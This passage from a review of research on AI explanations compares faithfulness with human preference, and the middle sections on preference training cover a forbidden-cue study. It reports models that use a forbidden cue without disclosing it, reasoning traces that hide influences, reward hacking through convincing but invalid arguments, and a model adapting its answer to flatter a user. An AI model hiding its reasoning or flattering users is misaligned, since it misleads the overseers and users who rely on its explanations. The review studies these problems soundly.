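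No people took part in this study, so it doesn't show how well human readers would do. The judges were open models of moderate size, and untrained judges improved as they got larger, so a stronger one might come closer to the ceiling. But among the trained judges, the smallest did about as well as the largest, which suggests that the text itself limits how well a judge can do. If so, human readers, who see the same text and have never seen a measured advantage, are unlikely to do much better.

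Advantage and deletion can give different results for the same step, because an answer can depend on a step that does not make that answer more likely. Suppose a model always solves a certain logic problem, and one step works out part of the expression. The step has no advantage, because the model would have worked out that part anyway and was already certain to reach the answer. Yet a mistake in the step could have led to a wrong answer, so in another sense the answer depended on it.

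The measure can also be used to assess whole traces. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model 100 stories of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a cue in favour of the writer, the model followed it 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces had a consequential step. In the other 85%, no step clearly changed the likely outcome. A trace could mention the cue, and so pass the usual test of faithfulness, even if neither that sentence nor any other affected the answer.

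Similarly, the Qwen3 models had fewer traces with consequential steps on easier datasets, including the grade-school problems that Levy and colleagues used. That supports the suspicion that many of the influences in their quiz affected the course of the trace but not the answer.

### Traces that lead other models to the same answer

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found that people's ratings of traces do seem to go together with how often the traces lead different models to the same answer. They gave one model's trace to other models in place of their own, after removing any sentence that stated the answer, and checked how often the models agreed. On medical calculations, such as working out a clinical score from a patient's notes, sharing a trace raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%.

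Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated the clarity of traces, how easily the answer followed from them, and their own confidence that they had understood the reasoning. They also ranked the traces from most to least understandable. Traces that produced more agreement between models got better ratings. Accuracy was also associated with the ratings, but less strongly.

The two studies tested different uses of traces, which may explain why their results look opposite. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, people gave their lowest ratings to the traces that were most useful for training other models. That training used thousands of traces, and it may work better when they are long and varied. Pal and colleagues had unchanged models read a single trace and finish the problem, which is closer to what a person does with an explanation. A clear argument could easily help a model finish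 a problem without being useful for training.

The evidence for a link between ratings and agreement is thin. There were many individual ratings but only four ways of producing a trace, so the comparison has only four data points. A correlation across so few points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Even if ratings and agreement were unrelated, they would rank the four methods in the same order one time in 24. Pal and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

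Agreement between models also isn't the same as faithfulness. Models still count as agreeing when a trace leads them all to the same wrong answer, and their agreement doesn't show whether the trace describes how the original model reached its answer. In this respect, measuring agreement resembles a simulation test with models as the readers. The trace can still give away the answer, for example in its last calculation.

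Two of the four methods used several models to build each trace piece by piece. At each step, two models proposed the next few words, and a third selected the proposal it scored as least surprising. The researchers ranked one of these composite traces highest overall, significantly ahead of the best trace from a single model (p = 0.005). Choosing unsurprising text at every step may well make a trace easy for both people and other models to follow, but the trace cannot be a faithful account of one model's reasoning because several models produced it.

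## Training language models on people's preferences among explanations

Developers also use people's preferences to train language models. If people approve of convincing explanations, faithful or not, this training could change how models explain their answers.

Preference training usually has three steps:

1. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score, until it usually scores the chosen response higher.
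3. They adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

If responses A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model in effect predicts that people will choose A with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A lead of 2 points therefore means an 88% chance.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common shortcut. It trains the language model on pairs of responses, ranked by people or a reward model, to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so the language model needs no further training.

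When a response includes an explanation, a single score covers both the answer and the explanation, so changing the explanation alone can raise the score. The reward model bases the score only on the text. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a valid proof and an invented argument can get the same score.

### A forbidden cue

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested whether training on such scores makes reasoning traces less faithful. They used two tasks in which the prompt contained a cue to the answer and an instruction not to use it:

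- **Maths.** The model answered multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt included a "math book" with the solution to the problem, and told the model not to use the solutions.
- **Pronouns.** The model chose a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence about someone at work. The cue was the person's profession, and the prompt told the model not to rely on stereotypes.

To measure how much the model relied on the cue, the researchers ran the same prompts without it. They swapped the solution for an unrelated one, or the profession for a neutral word such as "person". If the cue makes correct or stereotyped answers more common, the model is using it, and a faithful trace should mention it.

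The researchers first checked how one of their reward models scored different kinds of response. For 200 maths problems, another language model wrote a wrong response, a correct one that mentioned using the solutions, and a correct one that did not. Both correct responses tended to score above the wrong one, but the one that mentioned the solutions scored lower than the other. The penalty is reasonable because that response openly breaks an instruction, but a response that breaks it without saying so can look just like one that obeys it.

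Ferreira and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a training pair. The researchers did this separately with two publicly available reward models. In the table, a response counts as unfaithful if it gives the correct or stereotyped answer without mentioning the cue, and the model gives a different answer when the cue is removed.

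| Task and training | Correct or stereotyped, no cue | Correct or stereotyped, with cue | Mentioned the cue | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before | 56.7% | 74.8% | 1.6% | 24.8% |
| Maths, smaller reward model | 55.4% | 78.2% | 4.2% | 25.7% |
| Maths, larger reward model | 57.7% | 81.6% | 4.3% | 27.2% |
| Pronouns, before | 55.6% | 60.3% | 26.3% | 13.7% |
| Pronouns, smaller reward model | 55.4% | 63.4% | 15.1% | 13.2% |
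| Pronouns, larger reward model | 48.4% | 65.9% | 25.8% | 20.8% |

Training made the model rely more on the cue in all four cases. In maths, the cue's effect on accuracy grew from 18 points to 23 or 24. On the pronoun task with the larger reward model, the cue's effect on stereotyped answers grew from about 5 points to 18, but stereotypes appeared in the traces no more often than before.

The results are weaker evidence that training taught the model to hide the cue. In maths, 98% of traces didn't mention it before training and 96% didn't afterwards, so training could hardly have made omission more common. Mentions fell sharply only on the pronoun task with the smaller reward model. But they fell just as much when the prompt had no profession in it (from 14.3% to 3.9%), so the traces may simply have mentioned gender less in general. The language model that counted the mentions also agreed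 with human labels only 79% of the time on this task, compared with 95% in maths.

The "unfaithful" column contains some noise too. Before training, the profession raised the share of stereotyped answers by about 5 points, yet 13.7% of responses changed to the stereotyped answer without mentioning the profession. So at least about 9% must have changed the other way, which reliance on stereotypes can't explain. Some answers probably changed only because the wording changed.

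The effect was larger in some other conditions. When Ferreira and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and took the majority answer, the share of unfaithful responses in maths rose from 27% to 34% with either reward model. With a 3B version of Llama, it rose from 21% to 40%. For pronouns, the 8B model's share rose from 14% to 25% with the larger reward model but fell to 10% with the smaller one.

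Accuracy alone is a poor guide to reliance on the cue, as the results of best-of-16 selection show. In maths, selection by the larger reward model raised the 8B model's accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while mentions of the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Ferreira and colleagues present this as a growing potential for deceptive responses. But accuracy without the solution rose even more, from 56.4% to 78.6%, so most of the gain came from the reward model picking out correct answers. The fall in mentions amounts to about three responses out of 254. The pronoun results are stronger evidence for their claim, because the profession's effect on stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points while mentions rose by only 7 points.

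### Telling the reward model about the cue

As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues give the reward model a causal attribution, which is evidence about whether the cue changed the answer. For each response, they compare the answer with one the language model gives without the cue. If the two differ, they add a confession to the response before scoring it. In maths, the confession reads "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model already penalises such confessions, so it needs no retraining.

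The simpler of two versions adds the confession whenever the model's answers with and without the cue differ. The stricter version adds it only if the model gives the correct or stereotyped answer with the cue and a different one without it, which requires knowing the correct or stereotyped answer in advance. The table shows the share of unfaithful responses after DPO with the larger reward model.

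| Task and decoding | Before training | Ordinary scores | Simple version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, single response | 24.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| Maths, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| Pronouns, single response | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| Pronouns, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

Across both reward models, the remedy lowered the share of unfaithful responses in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary scores. It worked much better for pronouns than for maths. One likely reason is that the reward model scores a correct response above a wrong one, even if the correct response includes a confession. In maths, a response that uses the solution can therefore still score highest if no other response is correct. Pronoun choices earn no such bonus for correctness, so the penalty matters more.

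With best-of-16 selection and the larger reward model, the stricter version removed 41% of the cue's effect in maths and 71% with pronouns, compared with 9% and 32% for the simple version. Adding a confession to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from adding it to the right ones.

The remedy discourages the model from using the cue but does not directly reward it for admitting that it did. It adds the confession to every response that seems to have used the cue, including those that already mention it, so mentioning the cue brings no advantage. In maths, the stricter version left mentions of the cue at 1.8% with best-of-16 selection, about the same as with ordinary scores. The explanations became less misleading mainly because the model used the cue less often.

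The method also requires the developer to know which cue to remove and how to remove it without changing anything else. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the method relied on a single answer sampled without the cue. A model that answers with some randomness can change its answer by chance, so some confessions will be false. When the researchers tested their maths-trained models on software questions, the stricter version reduced reliance on the solutions in three of four comparisons, but hardly changed how often the models mentioned them.

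### Plausible and precise explanations

Most explanations don't involve a forbidden cue. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether explanations people find plausible also give them correct expectations about the model.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answers that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it misleads readers about the model.

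Chen and colleagues define the precision of an explanation as

precision = predictions that match the model's answer ÷ predictions that the explanation invites

Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation of a yes/no answer. Human annotators then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Average precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning traces were not clearly more precise than explanations written after the answer. To check the measure, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

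Other annotators' plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, or 0.021 using ranks). Different annotators' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38, so they agreed to some extent about which explanations were plausible. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more precise.

But their estimates of precision are noisy. An explanation implied an answer to only about six of its ten questions, so with a true precision of 80%, chance would give a standard deviation of about 16 points. This noise would weaken any correlation. If the reliabilities of precision and plausibility were 0.3 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.10. The observed correlations are even lower, so a strong link is unlikely, but a weak one is possible. Hong and Roth also note that Chen and colleagues didn't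 test what people would predict without explanations, so the precision figures include predictions that people could have made anyway.

Chen and colleagues' results are from 2023, and newer models' explanations do carry useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other language models predicted their answers to related questions about patients, employees, moral dilemmas and other cases, with and without their self-explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

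gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model, beyond a good general argument for the answer.

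But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A person who saw only the first answer might well approve of the explanation.

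Mayne and colleagues did not collect plausibility ratings, so their study doesn't show whether the near-zero correlation still holds. Their predictors were language models, which may use explanations better than people do. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy by only 2 points.

### Training on tests instead of approval

If approval is a poor measure of precision, developers can reward precision directly. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses the counterfactual simulation test as a training signal. A second language model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning trace and predicts how that model would answer an edited prompt. Traces that lead to a correct prediction become positive examples. When the prediction is wrong, the first model tries to rewrite its trace until the simulator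 predicts correctly.

In the main setting, the prompt contains a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the edited prompt omits it. On one dataset, the simulator detected the cue's influence in 12% of cases before training and 87% after, with under 3% false alarms. Instructions to write faithful traces helped far less than training.

Unlike Ferreira and colleagues' remedy, this method does not penalise the model for using the cue. In one case, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and says she thinks it wasn't. After training, the model writes in its trace that most people would disapprove, but that it will adjust its answer to match her view. This statement is useful to anyone checking the model for flattery, but a person choosing the nicer response might well rate it lower.

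When the edited prompts were ordinary related questions rather than prompts with planted cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better traces. Training on one kind of edit did not improve results on the other, and it barely helped with cues that argue against an answer.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar feedback to explanations of reward models. The explainer, a separate language model, reads two responses and names a behaviour that could have earned one of them a higher score, such as friendly, validating language. Another model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. The researchers pair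 explanations that pass both tests with ones that don't, and use the passing ones as the preferred examples for DPO.

They tried three explainers on each of three reward models. Training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests in all nine combinations, by 5 to 16 percentage points, to between 38% and 48%. The largest gain was from 32% to 48%, while GPT-4o without this training scored 36%. More than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. The explainers were also separate from the reward models whose scores they explained, so the results don't show that a language model can learn to explain its own answers this way.

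He and colleagues also used the explainer to identify six habits that raise one reward model's scores even when they don't improve the answer. These include padding, polished technical language and more assertive wording. Training on such scores could give self-explanations the same habits without making them more faithful.

### Preference training or the forbidden cue?

The increase in unfaithful traces probably comes from what the preferences reward, not from preference training itself. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* also uses DPO, but ranks each pair by a faithfulness test instead of by approval. This training generally improved results on the test used for ranking. Training on one test that alters the trace also improved results on another such test in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another,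 though the benefit depended on the test.

Ferreira and colleagues' scores support this. When they removed the instruction not to use the solutions, correct responses got high scores whether or not they mentioned the solutions. The penalty for acknowledging the solutions therefore came from the conflict between the cue and the instruction. But they compared these scores on only 200 problems with one reward model, and they did not train a model without the instruction. Such training might leave faithfulness unchanged or reduce it in another way, for example by favouring tidier traces that leave out real steps.

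The details of this conflict are artificial, but the same kind of conflict can arise in practice. A company may tell a hiring model to ignore gender, and people and reward models will then give a low rating to an explanation that says the model used it. If training had taught current models to hide such influences, their explanations should be especially misleading when a protected characteristic changes. Mayne and colleagues found little sign of this when models predicted people's incomes. Highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when a person's education changed, but no more common when their sex, race or age did. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because a model that ignores sex when making predictions has no such influence to disclose.

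Tests that plant a cue are also becoming less informative about the newest models, because a model that ignores the cue passes whether or not its explanations are faithful. In a summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that leading models no longer follow such cues the way older models did, and that Anthropic dropped its cue test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

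## Why preference and faithfulness come apart

People can prefer a less faithful explanation even when they rate explanations carefully and without bias. Someone who rates a single explanation sees the input, the output and the explanation, but faithfulness also depends on the model, which they can't see. Psychological biases can widen the gap between preference and faithfulness, and poor measurements can make it look larger than it is.

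### The same explanation for two models

Let x be the input, y the output, e the explanation and m the model. For a single case,

rating = R(x, y, e)

faithfulness = F(x, y, e, m)

If m changes while x, y and e stay the same, faithfulness can change, but the person has no reason to change their rating.

The toy classifier computes 3·snow + 1·snout and outputs "wolf" if the score is above 2. Suppose a second classifier computes 1·snow + 3·snout, with the same cut-off. Both give a wolf on snow a score of 4 and output "wolf".

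| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, first classifier | Comprehensiveness, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A highlights the snout | 1 | 3 |
| B highlights the snow | 3 | 1 |

B is more faithful to the first classifier and A is more faithful to the second. But a person who compares A and B sees the same photo, answer and two highlights in both cases, so whichever explanation they prefer will be the less faithful one for one of the classifiers. Asking a thousand people instead of ten would measure the preference more precisely, but neither that nor asking experts on wolves would solve this problem.

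In a real example from Palod and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the defences from only the problem and R1's answer, so it would have had the same material if another model had reached that answer in a different way. Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test also swaps in a different model, although random weights usually change the output too.

Preference and faithfulness can be correlated even if this argument is right. If 80 out of 100 classifiers rely on the snout, people who always prefer A will be right about those 80, but wrong about the 20 that rely on snow, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to find. The evaluator could do just as well without asking anyone, by assuming that every classifier relies on the snout.

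### When raters have evidence about the model

People who see several predictions can learn about the model from its outputs. The first classifier calls a wolf on grass a husky and the second calls it a wolf, so one such photo is enough to tell the classifiers apart. But if only 5% of photos show a wolf on grass or a husky on snow, someone who sees ten has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one such photo (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

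Feedback is stronger evidence when it concerns the reasons for a decision, as in Nofshin and colleagues' alien task, than when it concerns only the answer, as in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

Comparing two explanations side by side shows where they conflict. If A credits only the snout and B credits only the snow, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The comparison helps more when one explanation has a visible fault, as Sharma and colleagues' false justifications may have had.

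People could still tend to prefer the more faithful methods in a set. The argument above uses the same explanation for both classifiers, but a faithful method would highlight the snow for the first and the snout for the second. A method that estimates importance badly might also produce patchy maps, in which case people who dislike such maps would tend to choose the more faithful methods without knowing anything about the model.

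There is little evidence so far on whether people prefer faithful explanations. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, participants liked LIME best, although it did no better than random scores on the faithfulness test. But the study compared only three methods, too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

People also don't always use the evidence they have. For example, participants in Spillner and colleagues' study did not object to reasons that the AI could not have had.

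### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people think they understand how things work better than they do, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. They overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

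In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who use SHAP. They showed 107 crowd workers a table of loan requests with a model's predicted risk of default, first without explanations and then with each cell coloured by its SHAP value. The workers wrote down how they thought the model behaved, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw how many they had got right. After every stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features.

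| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Saw the predictions only | 4.33 |
| Saw the SHAP explanations | 4.75 |
| Wrote a description of the model | 4.61 |
| Answered the questions | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.64 |

The workers got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Their ratings fell significantly only when they saw their results. In a parallel study with 40 people and a moderator, ratings also fell after the writing stage, from 4.60 to 3.95. The crowd workers spent about seven minutes writing, compared with about 11 in the moderated study, so they may not have thought hard enough to notice the gaps in their understanding.

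The explanations raised the average rating by only 0.42 points, so they were not the main source of the overconfidence. Some of the final drop would probably occur in anyone who learns they did badly on a test. No group took the test without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations taught people.

People can overestimate how well they understand a model even when the explanation is faithful. For example, a SHAP value describes one prediction, so people misunderstand the model if they treat it as a rule for every prediction. Conversely, Rong and colleagues cite a study in which showing people the inside of a model improved their measured understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood it.

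In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), fifty people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier, in cases where the researchers had a good idea of the true answer. Participants were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Reasons without information

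In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she asked to copy five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. When her reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed. Psychologists call such reasons placebic.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports the same comparison with a meal-planning app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, chose meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw no explanations, and another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw real explanations, which described how the algorithm calculated calories and nutrients and its degree of certainty.

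Participants rated the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" on a scale where 5 means strong agreement. The median answer was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other two groups. So placebic explanations had the same effect as real ones on this choice, but produced a little less trust. Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests because the groups were so small.

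In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test with 189 people. They practised choosing the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each answer, one group read a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. Another group read an informative one, for example that this person will live long and should file later to get larger monthly payments. A third group read no explanation.

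In a test without help, people's answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The informative group's error was significantly smaller than the placebic group's (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller than that of the group without explanations (p = 0.07). The informative group did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the group without explanations.

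Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found placebic and informative explanations equally satisfying. Their test of satisfaction with the agent supports this, since it ruled out a difference of half a point or more on a seven-point scale. But two of the three statements used to measure that satisfaction were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. On the statements about whether the explanations had helped, the informative ones scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. That difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but this experiment would detect a true difference that large only about four times in ten.

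The study also gives little support to the idea that any reason is better than none. People who read placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice section than people who read no explanation. Invented explanations also did not make people follow the AI more often in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

### Simple, fluent and familiar explanations

People can rate a poor explanation as highly as a good one because they overestimate how well they understand how something works (the illusion of explanatory depth) or accept a reason that gives no real information (a placebic reason). If they also favour explanations that are simple, easy to read or in line with their beliefs, they may rate the poor one higher.

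*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested the preference for simplicity by asking students to explain an alien's two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that causes both symptoms, or two diseases that each cause one. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% found the single-disease explanation more satisfying.

In a second experiment, Lombrozo told students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, 610 had the second disease and 620 had the third. The chance of having both common diseases is (610 ÷ 750) × (620 ÷ 750) ≈ 67%, ten times the 7% chance of having the rare one. More than a third of students still chose the single disease. Over all eight versions, students chose as though the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely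 as the two-disease one.

The preference for simple explanations depends on the situation. Lombrozo found that people could overcome it when the information clearly favoured two diseases. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* found that simplicity had little or no effect, probably because people were told how likely the causes were to occur together. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference was strongest when the causes explained two independent effects, and it reversed under a different causal structure.

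A preference for fewer causes would lead people away from faithful explanations whenever a model relies on many features. But Ramon and colleagues' participants mostly chose explanations with six features over ones with three, and Winikoff's chose the full explanation in two scenarios and the shorter one in two others. Neither study closely matches Lombrozo's alien experiment. Students in that experiment chose between rival diagnoses, whereas a six-feature explanation adds to a three-feature one.

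Ease of reading, or fluency, more plausibly affects how people judge AI explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people faithful explanations of simple models and asked what could be concluded from them. People best understood lists of feature importance and pictures of the model's decision regions, but they were also most likely to read too much into these. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. An explanation that is easy to understand can therefore mislead people even when everything in it is true.

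Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested false explanations. Their 589 participants rated the truth of 20 trivia statements or news headlines, then could revise their ratings after reading an AI's feedback. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, but people found logically invalid explanations less credible, so coherence affected credibility even when the content was false. However, these explanations were about the world, not a model, and the honest ones may have changed beliefs less because people who are already right have less to change.

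Prior belief can affect what people see in the evidence as well as how they rate an explanation. In experiments from 1967 that Lombrozo cites, people reported nonexistent correlations between diagnostic signs and psychiatric conditions, but only when those correlations matched what they already believed.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them. A faithful explanation of an accurate but unusual model could lead people to underrate the model in the same way. Sometimes people's prior beliefs favour the faithful explanation instead, as they may have for the middling classifier in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment.

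### Gaps created by the measurements

Some of the apparent gap may come from how researchers word their questions. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* uses this example to argue that people can confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. People rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, similarly report that clearer rating instructions made people's estimates more accurate.

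A question such as "Did this help you understand the answer?" has the same problem, because people could take it to be about understanding the subject or understanding the model. Clearer wording may not be enough, though. Hase and Bansal asked whether an explanation showed "why the system thought what it did" and still found no evidence that ratings predicted accuracy, although their intervals were wide.

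Ratings also can't distinguish between explanations that hardly differ in their effects. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. Each person saw only one kind of feature importance bar chart, with bars taken from SHAP, from the weights of ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of weighted sum), or from random numbers. One version of the data had 19 features and the other had 27. The table shows how often people chose the right model with each kind of chart.

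| Data | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| 27 features | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Both versions | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

Ridge and lasso charts showed the models' own weights, yet overall they helped people no more than random numbers did. People may have relied instead on the error that the interface displayed for each model. Choosing the model with the lower error would have been right in five of ten trials with 19 features and six of ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the scores of the people who saw random bars. Dinu and colleagues suggest this reason but say that testing it needs a separate experiment. They also found that the choice of items generally affected accuracy more than the type of explanation did.

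Faithfulness metrics are themselves uncertain. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists three choices that affect deletion tests: how large the altered regions are, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the model's confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated images. Which heatmap ranked best depended on the measure of localisation, and none of the resulting rankings matched the faithfulness scores. One heatmap passed the faithfulness check but was worse than a random heatmap at locating the relevant pixels.

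If two faithfulness metrics rank methods in opposite orders, as Tomsett and colleagues' did, any preference that agrees with one will disagree with the other. A study that uses only one metric could therefore find that people like faithful explanations or that they dislike them, depending on the metric.

A small study can easily miss a real correlation, but small samples can't explain every failure to find one. Schuff and colleagues' test of perceived predictability, for example, was large enough to rule out anything stronger than a weak correlation with accuracy.

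### Which causes fit which results

Each cause predicts a different pattern, and most of them have at least one result that fits poorly.

| Cause | What one would expect | Result that fits | Result that fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't see the model | Ratings stay the same if only the model changes | Palod and colleagues' defences rated as helpful | Nofshin and colleagues' participants rated faithful lists higher, after feedback |
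| Illusion of explanatory depth | High ratings that fall after a poor test result | Chromik and colleagues' crowd workers | Their ratings were already above 4 without explanations |
| Placebic reasons | Empty reasons work about as well as real ones | Meal choices in Eiband and colleagues' app | Spillner and colleagues' explanations did not increase agreement |
| Simplicity | People choose the explanation with fewer causes | Lombrozo's alien diagnoses | Ramon and colleagues' participants chose six features over three |
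| Fluency | People choose the clearest text, whatever its source | Bhambri and colleagues' program-written traces | Lim and colleagues' participants found plain traces easiest but slightly preferred plans |
| Prior belief | Ratings depend on whether the reason is the expected one | Han and colleagues' experts | Ratings were also poor guides to accuracy on Baer and colleagues' abstract graphs |
| Vague questions | Specific wording restores the link | Shymanski and colleagues' enjoyment statements | Hase and Bansal's specific question |
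| Methods that hardly differ | Real and random explanations get similar results | Dinu and colleagues' charts with 19 features | SHAP did better than random bars with 27 features |

The illusion of explanatory depth, placebic reasons and vague questions can explain why people rate faithful and unfaithful explanations about equally. They don't explain as well why people gave their highest ratings to Palod and colleagues' defences and Bhambri and colleagues' program-written traces, neither of which recorded how a model reached its answer.

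Fluency could explain those ratings, because both kinds of text were easy to follow. Prior belief could too, because both gave the reasons people would expect for the answer. To separate the two effects, researchers would need some texts that are easy to read but give an unexpected reason, and others that are hard to read but give the expected one.

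## Choosing an evaluation when the measures disagree

A team comparing explanation methods may find that one is the most faithful, another helps people most, and people prefer a third. Researchers disagree about what the team should do next. Some would stop using plausibility as a criterion, some would judge explanations by what people can do with them, and others would first ask which decision the explanation is for.

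### The case against plausibility

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) recommends against using plausibility to choose or train explanation methods. The paper cites a review of new explanation methods in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used by 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation.

The main objection concerns cases where the model is wrong. If a developer keeps the same model but switches to a method that produces more plausible explanations, the explanations of wrong answers will tend to become more convincing too, because the new method doesn't make plausibility depend on whether the answer is correct.

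The paper proves that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, a person working with the AI can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Here is a simple version of the argument. Suppose a person accepts a share q of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong, and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If the AI's accuracy is a and the person's is h, then

team accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·h

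This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of a and h. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, accepting half the suggestions gives 75% and accepting all gives 80%. More convincing explanations can raise q, but at best the team becomes as good as the AI alone.

To do better, people have to accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones. If the same person accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy is

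0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 86%

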